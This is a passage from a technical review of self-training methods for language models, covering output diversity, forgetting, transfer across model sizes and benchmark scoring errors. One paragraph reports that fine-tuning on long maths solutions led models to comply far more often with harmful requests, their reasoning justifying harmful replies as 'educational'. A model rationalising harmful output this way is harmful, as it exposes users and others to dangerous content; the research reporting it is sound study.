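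In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in self-training. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the MATH dataset's solutions, then tried several ways of training it on solutions it generated itself. Their main experiment ran for nine rounds without resetting the model between rounds.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt (%) | MATH, 32 attempts (%) | GSM8K, 1 attempt (%) | GSM8K, 32 attempts (%) |
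|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own solutions | 17.0 | 60.8 | 36.6 | 88.5 |
| STaR-style | 22.8 | 60.0 | 40.5 | 89.9 |
| Continuous, filtered by answer | 23.0 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 88.1 |
| Continuous, with scores for each step | 23.2 | 62.6 | 46.8 | 91.4 |
| B-STaR | 27.8 | 67.2 | 53.8 | 93.6 |

With continuous training and the answer filter, the variety of equations in the model's correct solutions fell sharply, but the range of problems it could solve shrank much less. The share of MATH problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell by 3.6 points, compared with only 0.8 points under STaR-style training. Under continuous training, the share of problems for which 32 attempts produced at least four different correct solutions rose from 31.2% to 38.2%. The model could no longer solve a few problems that it had barely been able to solve before, but it solved many others more reliably.

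Other studies also differ on how widespread the narrowing is. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds the largest losses of variety on easier tasks with one dominant strategy, as the example of A and B would suggest. The models in that study still varied their wording while repeating the same content, so a count of different phrases could miss the loss. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent collapse in models trained with reinforcement learning. When accuracy on one attempt rose, success over several attempts generally rose too.

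### Keeping the variety

B-STaR tries to preserve variety by changing the settings between rounds. Before each round, it tests different temperatures and filter thresholds on a small set of questions. For each question, it counts the solutions that pass the filter (n) and the different correct ones among them (m), and calculates

min(m / m*, 1) × m / n

where m* is the wanted number of correct solutions per question. The score is highest when every question has enough correct solutions and no wrong ones get through. B-STaR then uses the settings with the best average score. In the mathematics experiment, it chose a temperature of 0.5 at first and mostly around 1.1 later, a rise similar to the one that suited PaLM-540B after LMSI.

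Changing only the temperature raised accuracy on MATH from 23.2% to 25.0%, changing only the threshold raised it to 24.6%, and changing both raised it to 27.8%. With the stronger Llama-3.1-8B, B-STaR reached 29.2%, just one point above the best older method. Part of its advantage over plain STaR comes from a second model that scores each reasoning step, so the results don't measure the effect of variety alone.

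Dang and colleagues instead average the parameters of two versions of the model, one from early in fine-tuning and one from late. The averaged model was at least as accurate as the late version on one attempt, and it recovered nearly all the lost success over many attempts. On a set of MATH problems, choosing among many attempts worked 5% to 7% better with the averaged model than with the late version. The technique came from work on image models, where averaging a fine-tuned model with the model it started from improved results on unfamiliar data.

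A third remedy is to include data from outside the loop. *No Model Required* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models retrained only on their own text inevitably drift towards repetitive output. Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing in data from a fixed source each round limits how far the model drifts, while still allowing some improvement. In the example of A and B, if half the training data always had the original 60–40 mix, A's share would level off at about 68%. Accuracy would settle at 80% in the training domain and 56% in the other. The mixture would therefore prevent most of the loss in the other domain, but also most of the gain in the training domain.

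Another option is to vary the selection rule or the number of models. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) analyses retraining that chooses at random between two reward functions, so that one preference doesn't decide every selection. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divides a fixed amount of data among several models, which then train on their combined output. A single model predicted text best at the start, but four models did best on average over ten rounds. The models were small, and the test measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could solve unfamiliar problems.

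### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose abilities by changing parameters that other tasks depend on. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a tiny model that learned four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and a variant of addition. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

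They prevented this with *replay*. Before each new task, they sampled examples of the old tasks from the model itself and mixed them into the training. The forgetting disappeared, even though the model had received no new information about the old tasks. In their larger experiments, they added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × change on the replayed text

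The second term measures how far the model's predictions on its old text have moved, and λ sets how much that matters.

In one of these experiments, which is closer to ordinary practice, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They measured forgetting on three sets of general knowledge and science questions, including CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. Fine-tuning without the replay penalty lowered the scores, and adding the penalty prevented almost all of the loss. The model generated the replayed text without being given a question or instruction, and the text included openings of stories, scientific articles and computer programs.

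Training on self-generated text is therefore not harmful in itself. These samples protected the model because they were unfiltered and covered a wide range of subjects. STaR trains on a much narrower selection, using only the successful attempts from one dataset. But a model's own rationales are already fairly probable, so learning them should require smaller changes than learning Verilog. The forgetting in these experiments may therefore be worse than any that STaR causes.

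Forgetting also depends on how the model is trained. Lower learning rates, meaning smaller adjustments at each step, reduced forgetting but required more steps. Small models that had already trained on a lot of text had little spare capacity, so they could learn new material only by overwriting old material. Xu and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters in their mathematics experiment. In the one comparison that Marek and colleagues report, a model trained this way learned less and forgot more than one that was fully fine-tuned.

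*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that reasoning models can also stop writing complete rationales after ordinary fine-tuning, even when their accuracy on the new task does not drop. Many fine-tuning datasets contain no rationales, so this problem is more likely with answer-only training than with STaR.

Developers already use replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing new training material with responses from the unmodified starting model, some with reasoning and some without, to preserve both ways of answering. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether forgetting explains STaR's losses on other tasks. If it does, adding broad, unfiltered samples from the starting model to STaR's training data should reduce those losses without removing the gain on the training task.

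## Fourth explanation: transfer depends on model size, breadth of data and length of training

The fourth explanation is that self-generated reasoning can transfer well, but not when the model is small, the data come from a single source or training stops too early. This would explain why PaLM-540B, trained on six datasets together, transferred better than the much smaller Mistral-7B, which was trained on one dataset at a time.

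ReGenesis shows that these conditions can't be the whole cause. Peng and colleagues tested ReGenesis with the same small model, single training datasets, learning rate and three passes through the data as STaR, and it still improved results on 28 of the 30 train-test pairs. The conditions could still contribute, because a large model or a broad training set might make up for faults in the rationales that a small model trained on one dataset can't overcome.

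### Model size

Huang and colleagues also tried LMSI on UL2, a public model with 20 billion parameters, about one twenty-seventh the size of PaLM-540B. The table gives in-domain accuracy with one rationale per question.

| Test set | UL2 (%) | Change | PaLM-540B (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.4 → 6.1 | +0.7 | 56.5 → 73.5 | +17.0 |
| DROP | 11.1 → 11.4 | +0.3 | 70.6 → 76.2 | +5.6 |
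| ARC-Challenge | 49.9 → 50.9 | +1.0 | 85.2 → 88.3 | +3.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 53.6 → 53.8 | +0.2 | 86.4 → 93.0 | +6.6 |
| ANLI-A2 | 35.9 → 35.4 | −0.5 | 58.9 → 65.3 | +6.4 |
| ANLI-A3 | 33.8 → 34.4 | +0.6 | 60.6 → 67.3 | +6.7 |

UL2 gained 0.4 points on average and PaLM-540B gained 7.6. Huang and colleagues suggest that a larger model captures more complex meaning, so its own rationales give it more to learn from. A simpler explanation for GSM8K is that UL2's majority vote was right on only 6.4% of the test questions, so most of the rationales LMSI kept for training probably ended in a wrong answer.

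That doesn't explain the results on DROP and ARC-Challenge. Voting raised UL2's accuracy there by 5.7 and 5.0 points, so the winning rationales were better than its usual ones, yet training on them raised accuracy by only 0.3 and 1.0 points. UL2 is smaller than PaLM, but its pretraining also differed, so size may not be the only reason it learned so little. Huang and colleagues report no tests of UL2 on unseen datasets, but a model that has barely improved on its training tasks has little improvement to transfer.

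The best early evidence on transfer in large models comes from *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained PaLM 2, Google's successor to PaLM, with ReST-EM, a method close to STaR. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, and the researchers kept up to ten correct ones per problem. They left out rationalization because, in early trials, it produced many more false-positive rationales. They trained other copies on 2,342 introductory programming problems from a dataset called APPS, filtering solutions by whether they passed the problem's test cases.

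The larger version of PaLM 2 gained slightly more than the smaller ones, with 6.3 points against 5.9 on MATH and 6.4 against 5.6 on APPS. Differences this small could be noise, but the larger model started from higher scores, where further gains are usually harder.

Training PaLM 2 on MATH also raised its scores on GSM8K, and training it on APPS raised them on HumanEval, another programming test. Both tests resemble the training data, but Singh and colleagues also used BIG-Bench Hard, where Mistral-7B lost 13.4 points after STaR training on GSM8K. PaLM 2 had no major loss on any of the collection's 23 tasks. When the prompt asked for rationales, both trained models scored higher than the starting model, though the one trained on APPS only slightly. When the prompt asked for answers alone, all three scored about the same, which suggests that the training improved the reasoning itself.

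Each copy of PaLM 2 was trained on a single dataset, so broad training data can't be the reason it didn't get worse as Mistral did. Model size might be the reason, but the two experiments also used different training problems, prompts and numbers of rationales.

The trained PaLM 2 also did well on the 2023 Hungarian high school final exam in mathematics, where only GPT-4 scored higher among the models compared. The comparison did not include PaLM 2 before this training, so it gives little evidence about transfer.

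Two further results from MATH support the view that self-generated solutions aren't harmful in themselves. The trained model was more likely than the starting model to solve a problem at least once, however many attempts the two were given, so training hadn't narrowed its range as the third explanation predicts. Singh and colleagues also found that the model scored higher when trained on its own solutions than on human-written ones, with one solution to each of the same 5,000 or so questions.

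### Breadth of the training data

Peng and colleagues tested the effect of breadth by mixing their five training datasets while keeping the total at 7,000 examples. Each mixture contained 3,500 examples from each of two datasets, 2,333 from each of three, or 1,750 from each of four. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on each combination, using ReGenesis's training settings and three random seeds, and averaged the results.

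Out-of-domain accuracy generally rose or held steady as the number of datasets increased. ASDIV, AQUA and ANLI benefited most, while BIG-Bench Hard hardly moved.

Scores on ASDIV and AQUA, which are both mathematical tests, may have risen partly because larger mixtures were more likely to include mathematics. Two of the five training datasets are mathematical. If the researchers drew datasets at random, a mixture of two would contain no mathematics 30% of the time, a mixture of three 10% of the time, and a mixture of four never. ANLI is better evidence for breadth, since none of the five training datasets is about natural language inference.

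The experiment didn't include a run on 7,000 examples from a single dataset, so it doesn't measure the effect of going from one dataset to two, which matters most for explaining STaR's results. Peng and colleagues also didn't repeat the experiment with STaR or LMSI.

### More rounds or more passes

A model can train for longer by going through more rounds, each with newly written rationales, or by making more passes over the same text. Singh and colleagues tested additional rounds of training on MATH and found that they kept raising accuracy on both MATH and GSM8K. The large model reached 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many sampled solutions.

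On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS had less than a third as many training problems as MATH. They also found that fine-tuning the original model in each round, as STaR does, gave about the same accuracy on APPS as continuing from the previous round's model, but much better accuracy on HumanEval. Two models can therefore score about the same on the training task but differ in how well they transfer.

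*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated passes over the training data. The models trained on long mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B, a larger model than any of them, rather than on their own rationales. The solutions included false starts, changes of approach and checks. The researchers kept one solution with a correct final answer for each of 20,480 problems, then fine-tuned several models that had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, mainly Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B.

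After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics, slightly better at programming and science, and worse at following instructions. Earlier studies had found the same pattern and concluded that fine-tuning teaches a model to memorize. Ren and colleagues continued for eight passes. Scores on several unseen kinds of task fell at first, then recovered and ended above the starting model's. Testing the model during the dip would therefore have shown a decline that further training reversed.

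The model's responses grew sharply longer early in training and then gradually shortened, and the longest responses tended to come when scores were lowest. Ren and colleagues counted phrases that signal checking or a change of approach. Early in training, the model often wrote very long responses that kept exploring unproductive paths. Later, its correct responses contained more checking, and it reached higher accuracy with less text. The model seems to have learned to imitate long reasoning before it could use it well, although phrase counts are only rough evidence of this.

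The researchers then asked whether the improvement came from repetition or simply from more training steps. The three runs below all made 640 updates to Qwen3-14B. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format.

| Training data | GPQA-Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
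|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| About 20,000 examples, one pass | 46.8 | 45.4 | 59.8 |
| About 2,500 examples, eight passes | 59.9 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| About 20,000 examples, eight passes | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |

The runs in the second and third rows had the same amount of training, and the one that made eight passes over the small set did better on all three tests. The last row shows a further benefit from more problems, but that run also used eight times as many examples in each update.

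More training could eventually hurt, depending on the learning rate. With 16 passes, scores held up or kept improving if the rate fell over time. If it stayed constant, some out-of-domain scores declined late in training. If it was constant and twice as high, most scores dropped, including those in mathematics, and responses grew longer again.

A dip of this kind may not occur in STaR. Long rationales from a stronger model are hard to imitate, but a model's own rationales are already fairly probable and, in the STaR experiments on Mistral-7B, were only a few sentences long. Longer training on self-generated text doesn't consistently help. Further rounds improved PaLM 2's results on MATH but worsened them on APPS. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, Mistral-7B's accuracy on unfamiliar algebra problems fell over the rounds of ordinary fine-tuning.

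### The quality of the solutions

Ren and colleagues next changed the solutions while keeping the model and training schedule the same. One training set kept only the short final write-up from each of Qwen3-32B's solutions, without the exploration before it. Another used human-written solutions to the same problems, which were usually short and sometimes left out steps. A third used Qwen3-32B's long solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 42 from 3, 5 and 9 with (5 + 9) × 3. The results are for Qwen3-14B.

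| Training solutions | MATH-500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long, by Qwen3-32B | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Final write-ups only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long, for Countdown | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

On LiveCodeBench, training on the long solutions raised accuracy by 17.6 points, while training on the human-written ones lowered it by 17.1, although both sets used the same mathematics problems. More training on the human-written set recovered little or none of the lost accuracy. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to the low quality of the human solutions, but these also differed in style from what Qwen would normally write, which could have caused part of the drop.

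This result counts against a simple version of the fourth explanation. Model size, choice of problems and length of training were all fixed, yet transfer was strongly positive or strongly negative depending only on the text of the solutions.

The Countdown results are evidence against the importance of broad data. The game involves only basic arithmetic, yet training on it raised Qwen3-14B's scores in mathematics, programming and science. Ren and colleagues think the model learned general procedures from the long solutions, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. However, instruction following got slightly worse.

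Training on the long mathematics solutions also made all three main models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, an undesirable form of transfer. The increase was much smaller after training on the final write-ups. Qwen3-14B's reasoning often contained justifications for a harmful reply, for example that it was for educational purposes. By an automatic count, such justifications appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training on the write-ups, and 67.3% after training on the long solutions.

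### Stronger and weaker models

To isolate the effect of the model, Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same long mathematics solutions. The 14-billion-parameter model improved across most kinds of task. The 8- and 4-billion-parameter models recovered from the early dip but gained less. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained very little or got worse on every benchmark, including mathematics, and its responses stayed long. The researchers conclude that a weak model copies the wordiness of the solutions without learning the procedures in them.

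Models of neighbouring sizes sometimes gained very different amounts. On LiveCodeBench, the 14-billion-parameter model gained 17.6 points and the 8-billion-parameter model 1.9. After Countdown training, the 14-billion model gained 8.9 points on GPQA-Diamond and the 8-billion model 1.9. Larger models didn't always gain more, though. InternLM2.5-20B, which is bigger than both but weaker at reasoning, gained less than one point in mathematics from Countdown training.

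These findings may overstate how much size matters for self-training. All four Qwen models were imitating the same 32-billion-parameter teacher, and the gap between student and teacher was largest for the smallest model. A small model learning from its own rationales doesn't face that gap. Starting from models without instruction tuning may also have inflated the gains, because part of the improvement could come from learning to answer questions properly. InternLM2.5-20B scored 20.9% on GPQA-Diamond before Countdown training, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and 25.3% afterwards.

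### A closed loop without known answers

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested how far a model can improve using only its own judgement. In their closed-loop setup, the model receives a set of questions and has to produce all the other training data itself, including solutions, feedback and verdicts. LMSI works under nearly the same restriction, but it uses voting, whereas the model in this study acts as a verifier and judges whole solutions.

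The verifier judges each solution several times. A solution counts as good if the share of "correct" verdicts reaches a threshold, and as bad if the share of "incorrect" verdicts reaches it. With ten verdicts and a threshold of 0.7, for example, a solution with eight "correct" verdicts is good, one with two is bad, and the researchers discard one with five. The model then trains on pairs of good and bad solutions with direct preference optimization instead of ordinary fine-tuning.

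The main experiments use Knights and Knaves puzzles, where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Anna says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Ben were telling the truth, Anna would be a knight who had lied, which is impossible. So Ben is a knave and Anna is a knight. Each added person doubles the number of possible answers, from four with two people to 256 with eight, so Qi and colleagues could train on easy puzzles and test on harder ones.

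They compared four strategies:

- **Single-round verification.** The model writes solutions, judges them and trains once on the resulting pairs.
- **Revision.** The model revises a solution after feedback from its own verifier. A pair consists of a solution judged wrong and a revision judged right.
- **Iteration.** The model repeats the verification and training on the same puzzles.
- **Curriculum.** The model trains first on puzzles with two or three people, then on puzzles with four or five.

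For comparison, they trained models on pairs sorted by the true answers. The results below are for Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models, which scored 31.0% overall and 10.3% on puzzles with six to eight people before training. The training included no puzzles that large.

| Strategy | All puzzles, own verdicts (%) | All puzzles, known answers (%) | 6–8 people, own verdicts (%) | 6–8 people, known answers (%) |
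|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 40.7 | 46.6 | 17.5 | 21.4 |
| Revision | 42.2 | 46.6 | 17.1 | 21.4 |
| Iteration, three rounds | 44.1 | 52.6 | 19.7 | 25.0 |
| Curriculum | 44.8 | 53.3 | 20.6 | 28.2 |

The baseline for revision is the single round with known answers, and the baseline for iteration is a run that used known answers only in its last round.

Every strategy helped, and the gains carried over to puzzles larger than any in the training. Qi and colleagues say self-judged training still scores 8 to 13 points below training with known answers. The 13-point gap is between one round of self-judged training and two stages that used known answers. The table compares more closely matched training, and the gaps there are 4.4 to 8.5 points. They are larger for the longer strategies, which suggests that extra training helps more when the verdicts are reliable.

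The larger Gemma models relied less on known answers. With single-round training on known answers, the 1-billion-parameter model gained 4.7 points, the 4-billion model 15.6 and the 12-billion model 6.1. Revision without known answers recovered none of that gain in the smallest model, 72% in the middle one and 87% in the largest. The largest model reached 52.8% this way, compared with 53.6% with known answers. The smallest model often tried to correct solutions that were already right.

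More accurate verdicts didn't help the smallest model transfer what it learned to larger puzzles. Using known answers raised its accuracy on puzzles with two or three people from 20.9% to 32.6%, but its accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people went from 1.0% to 0.7%. This is the best evidence that some models are too weak to generalize from what they learn, even when the training signal is accurate.

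Harder puzzles are still the same kind of task. To look beyond that kind of task, Qi and colleagues trained two models on 20,000 questions from OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset that includes proofs and other problems with no simple answer to check.

| Test set | Gemma 3 4B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2 → 89.0 | 90.2 → 90.6 |
| MATH-500 | 75.8 → 77.4 | 73.5 → 76.0 |
| Hardest MATH problems | 53.7 → 55.1 | 49.7 → 51.5 |
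| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 84.5 → 87.4 | 91.9 → 92.3 |
| Knights and Knaves | 31.0 → 33.2 | 18.1 → 17.6 |

The average gains are 1.6 points for Gemma and 0.9 for Qwen. Qi and colleagues think the models couldn't reliably tell sound solutions to open-ended problems from plausible but flawed ones, though they note that the change of questions could also explain the result. They didn't train the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on this dataset, so its near-match with known answers has been shown only for the puzzles. Four of the five tests are mathematical. On the fifth, Knights and Knaves, one model gained 2.2 points and the other lost 0.5.

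## How much of the decline is a product of measurement

All four explanations assume that a model with a lower score on a new kind of task reasons worse on that task. But a score can also change because the model writes its answers in a different form, because the researchers prompted the starting model badly, or by chance.

These errors can bias the results in either direction. If a test underrates the starting model, any training looks better than it is, and a real decline can be hidden. Training looks worse than it is if the scoring program can't parse the trained model's answers. The ReGenesis study shows signs of both problems, and its tables are detailed enough to estimate how much they matter.

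### A jump of 33 points

Peng and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger model than Mistral-7B. They trained it on 10,000 examples from NumGLUE, whose questions mostly need arithmetic, and tested it on the same six out-of-domain datasets. The averages are calculated from their scores.

| Test set | Starting model (%) | After STaR (%) | After ReGenesis (%) |
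|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 88.2 | 88.3 (+0.1) | 89.2 (+1.0) |
| SVAMP | 86.8 | 87.9 (+1.1) | 91.1 (+4.3) |
| AQUA | 64.6 | 61.0 (−3.6) | 63.4 (−1.2) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 36.5 | 69.4 (+32.9) | 70.1 (+33.6) |
| ANLI | 53.4 | 52.3 (−1.1) | 53.9 (+0.5) |
| OpenBookQA | 82.2 | 81.2 (−1.0) | 83.8 (+1.6) |
| **Average change** | – | **+4.7** | **+6.6** |
| **Without BIG-Bench Hard** | – | **−0.9** | **+1.2** |

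Whether STaR seems to help depends on a single benchmark. Training on arithmetic nearly doubled the score on BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks include sorting words and judging whether an argument is valid, but barely changed the scores on arithmetic word problems. Better reasoning is unlikely to produce that pattern. Llama's starting score on BIG-Bench Hard also looks wrong. Before training, Llama scored 24 points lower than Mistral on that benchmark but 7 to 23 points higher on the other five tests.

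The most likely reason is that the scoring missed many of the untrained model's correct answers. Peng and colleagues used exact matching, which gives credit only for answers identical to the reference. BIG-Bench Hard tasks require different forms of answer, such as an option letter, a "yes" or "no", or a list of words. A model that ended with "so the second option must be right" could get no credit even if that option was correct, and either kind of training could have taught it to finish with a short, plain answer. The paper includes no responses to BIG-Bench Hard, so this is an inference.

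ReGenesis leads STaR by about 2 points here with or without BIG-Bench Hard. Both trained models had presumably learned to present their answers, so the scoring problem mostly cancels out between them. But transfer is defined by comparison with the starting model, where the problem doesn't cancel out. In the main experiment, with Mistral, leaving out BIG-Bench Hard changes little. STaR's average gain rises from 0.8 to 1.5 points, and ReGenesis's from 5.7 to 5.9.

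### Answers that the scorer can't read

STaR's largest loss with Mistral may have a similar cause. After training on GSM8K, the STaR model fell to 47.4% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the LMSI model scored 59.5%. The worked examples for LMSI end with "The answer is" and a number. Those for STaR end with three hash marks and a number, but the model's own rationales used three, four or five hash marks and sometimes added a unit, as in "16 hours". A scorer written for one format could fail to recognize answers in another.

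The evidence that the hash-mark ending lowered STaR's score is only circumstantial. STaR's prompt also had three worked examples where LMSI's had eight, and STaR added rationalization. The answers that Peng and colleagues print from the STaR model on GSM8K test questions contain no hash marks, although the researchers may have trimmed them. The two shortened versions of ReGenesis didn't use hash marks in their prompts, and they also scored below the starting model on BIG-Bench Hard. The hash marks could explain part of STaR's fall, but something else must have lowered those two scores.

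Scoring the same responses by two rules would show how much the score depends on how a response ends. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for three versions of a model on GSM8K. A strict rule, which looks for the words "The answer is", found no answer in 266, 227 and 256 of the test responses. A flexible rule, which takes the last number in the response, failed on at most one response. The strict rule therefore lowered the scores and affected the three versions unequally. The flexible rule also makes mistakes, because the last number may be an intermediate result or unrelated to the answer.

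Checking rejected answers can reverse a comparison between models. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, tested Qwen and DeepSeek models on 150 problems from MATH. The DeepSeek models were 7.9 points behind under automatic scoring. After a panel of three language models reviewed answers the scorer had rejected, the DeepSeek models were 6.9 points ahead. But the review covered 93% of DeepSeek's rejected answers and only 31% of Qwen's, so the new result doesn't show which models were better.

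Yang and Hou also found that 49 of the 450 Qwen responses reached the limit of 2,048 tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes) before giving an answer. A model that learns to write longer rationales could lose points on a new task in the same way, even if its reasoning were sound up to the cutoff.

Measurement problems still affect the scores of current models. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which uses problems from a linguistics olympiad, simple repairs such as removing item labels raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, initially recorded 168 reasoning failures in about 3,000 answers. That number fell to 77 after the researchers rewrote nine questions to state which answers were allowed.

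The order of the options can distort results too. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) found that the correct answer was option A for all 500 questions in their prepared version of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. A model could have scored 100% by always choosing A. After they shuffled the options, that strategy scored 23.8%. Training on one multiple-choice dataset could easily change how often a model picks each letter, and on a test with this flaw the resulting change in score would look like transfer.

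A direct way to detect such problems is to measure how often a response contains no usable answer. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) defines a response error rate:

RER = (responses that don't begin with any valid answer) / (all responses)

If the rate of unreadable answers rises from 5% to 20% after training while accuracy falls by 12 points, unreadable answers could account for the whole decline. If the rate stays at 5%, the model is probably giving more wrong answers. This definition of an unreadable answer suits short answers, so a test of written reasoning would need to look for a valid answer at the end instead.

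*WildSci* (2026) tracks a similar measure during reinforcement learning on multiple-choice science questions. The researchers could extract an answer from 89% of responses after five training steps and from about 95% by step 20. Accuracy kept rising after that, so the later gains can't have come mainly from better formatting. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), by contrast, much more of the gain came from improved formatting than from improved reasoning.

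Some format changes cause wrong answers as well as scoring errors. After the fine-tuning described in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid rationale for only 60% of GSM8K questions. It scored 98% on those questions and 80% overall, which implies that it was right about 53% of the time without a valid rationale. It may have written valid rationales mainly on easier questions, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, much of the model's ability seems to have survived, and a prompt that restored the rationales might recover some of the lost accuracy. The loss affects anyone using the model, but it isn't good evidence that the model has lost the ability to reason.

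### A stronger starting model

Peng and colleagues tested their models without worked examples in the prompt. For the five datasets used in training, they also report how the untrained Mistral performed with three worked examples. The table gives accuracy with one answer per question.

| Test set | Untrained, no examples (%) | Untrained, three examples (%) | STaR, no examples (%) | ReGenesis, no examples (%) |
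|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 68.3 | 46.3 | 63.6 |
| NumGLUE | 40.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.2 | 79.1 | 76.5 | 78.0 |
| ReClor | 57.6 | 59.4 | 57.8 | 68.4 |
| StrategyQA | 77.4 | 80.8 | 84.4 | 81.5 |
| **Average** | **59.4** | **67.0** | **62.7** | **68.7** |

Three examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's average by more than twice as much as STaR did. ReGenesis scored about 9 points higher than the untrained model without examples, but less than 2 points higher than the untrained model with them. On GSM8K, neither trained model matched the untrained one with a better prompt. ReGenesis's 9-point lead on ReClor is harder to explain by prompting.

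The comparison is unfair to the trained models, which had no examples. Examples might have improved their scores too, though perhaps by less than the starting model's if training had already taught them what the examples show. Peng and colleagues don't report that test, and they give no results with worked examples for the six out-of-domain datasets. Their results therefore don't show how much of ReGenesis's 5.7-point average transfer a better prompt could have supplied. A stronger baseline would also lower STaR's transfer, perhaps turning its small average gain into a loss, so poor prompting of the starting model can hide a decline but can't explain one.

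The effect is often large for models without instruction tuning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a small test, with 50 questions from each source, in which three worked examples raised the scores of the base version of Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 points.

Voting also has a large effect. STaR raised in-domain accuracy by an average of 3.3 points with one answer per question, and by 9.7 points with the most common of 15 answers. The difference is largest on NumGLUE, where voting lowered the untrained model's score from 40.6% to 38.2% but raised the STaR model's from 48.3% to 64.5%. One possible reason is that the untrained model wrote the same answer in several ways, such as "2", "2 moles" and "two moles of methane". If the program counted these as different answers, a correct majority could lose the vote. All the out-of-domain scores in the main experiment use voting, so they could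 contain the same error.

The paper also reports two different scores for the untrained Mistral on GSM8K with voting, 60.0% in one table and 56.3% in another, without explaining the difference. The LMSI score is 62.3% in both tables, so LMSI gained either 2.3 or 6.0 points, depending on which baseline is right.

### Weak baselines in other studies

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem in most of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. The papers reported much lower scores for the starting models than the models' developers reported or standardized tests measured. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured properly. One of the papers reported that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, by 21.4 points from about 49%. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model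 Reasoning* puts the untrained model at 64.3%, which would leave a gain of only about 6 points.

That calculation assumes that better testing would not also raise the trained model's score. Checking this would require testing both models in the same way. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and the models' individual responses so that others can make this comparison.

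Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to compare base and fine-tuned models fairly by preparing every model for the test. They first used reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer to teach each model the format. Then they trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer most of its attempts reached. Before this preparation, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by 27 points on average. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, except for models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's reasoning.

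Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the original gap came from familiarity with the task. But rewarding the majority answer is very similar to LMSI, so the preparation may have taught the base model some of the skills that the other models had learned from fine-tuning. The researchers did check that the models weren't just memorizing answers, and found that models prepared on half of MATH-500 did almost as well on the other half.

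A model can also do better without further training if it spends more computation on each answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a sampling method that does this, which nearly matched reinforcement learning on familiar tasks and did better on some unfamiliar ones. If a trained model can't beat such a method on a new task, its score isn't evidence that it learned new reasoning, though it may still be useful because it uses less computation per answer.

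Faulty training software can weaken the models themselves. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced poor fine-tuning results in a series of papers to two bugs in common training software. To save memory, the software processes each batch of examples in small groups and is supposed to add up their effects before adjusting the model. Because of one bug, only the first group in each batch counted. The other bug gave the wrong weight to examples of different lengths.

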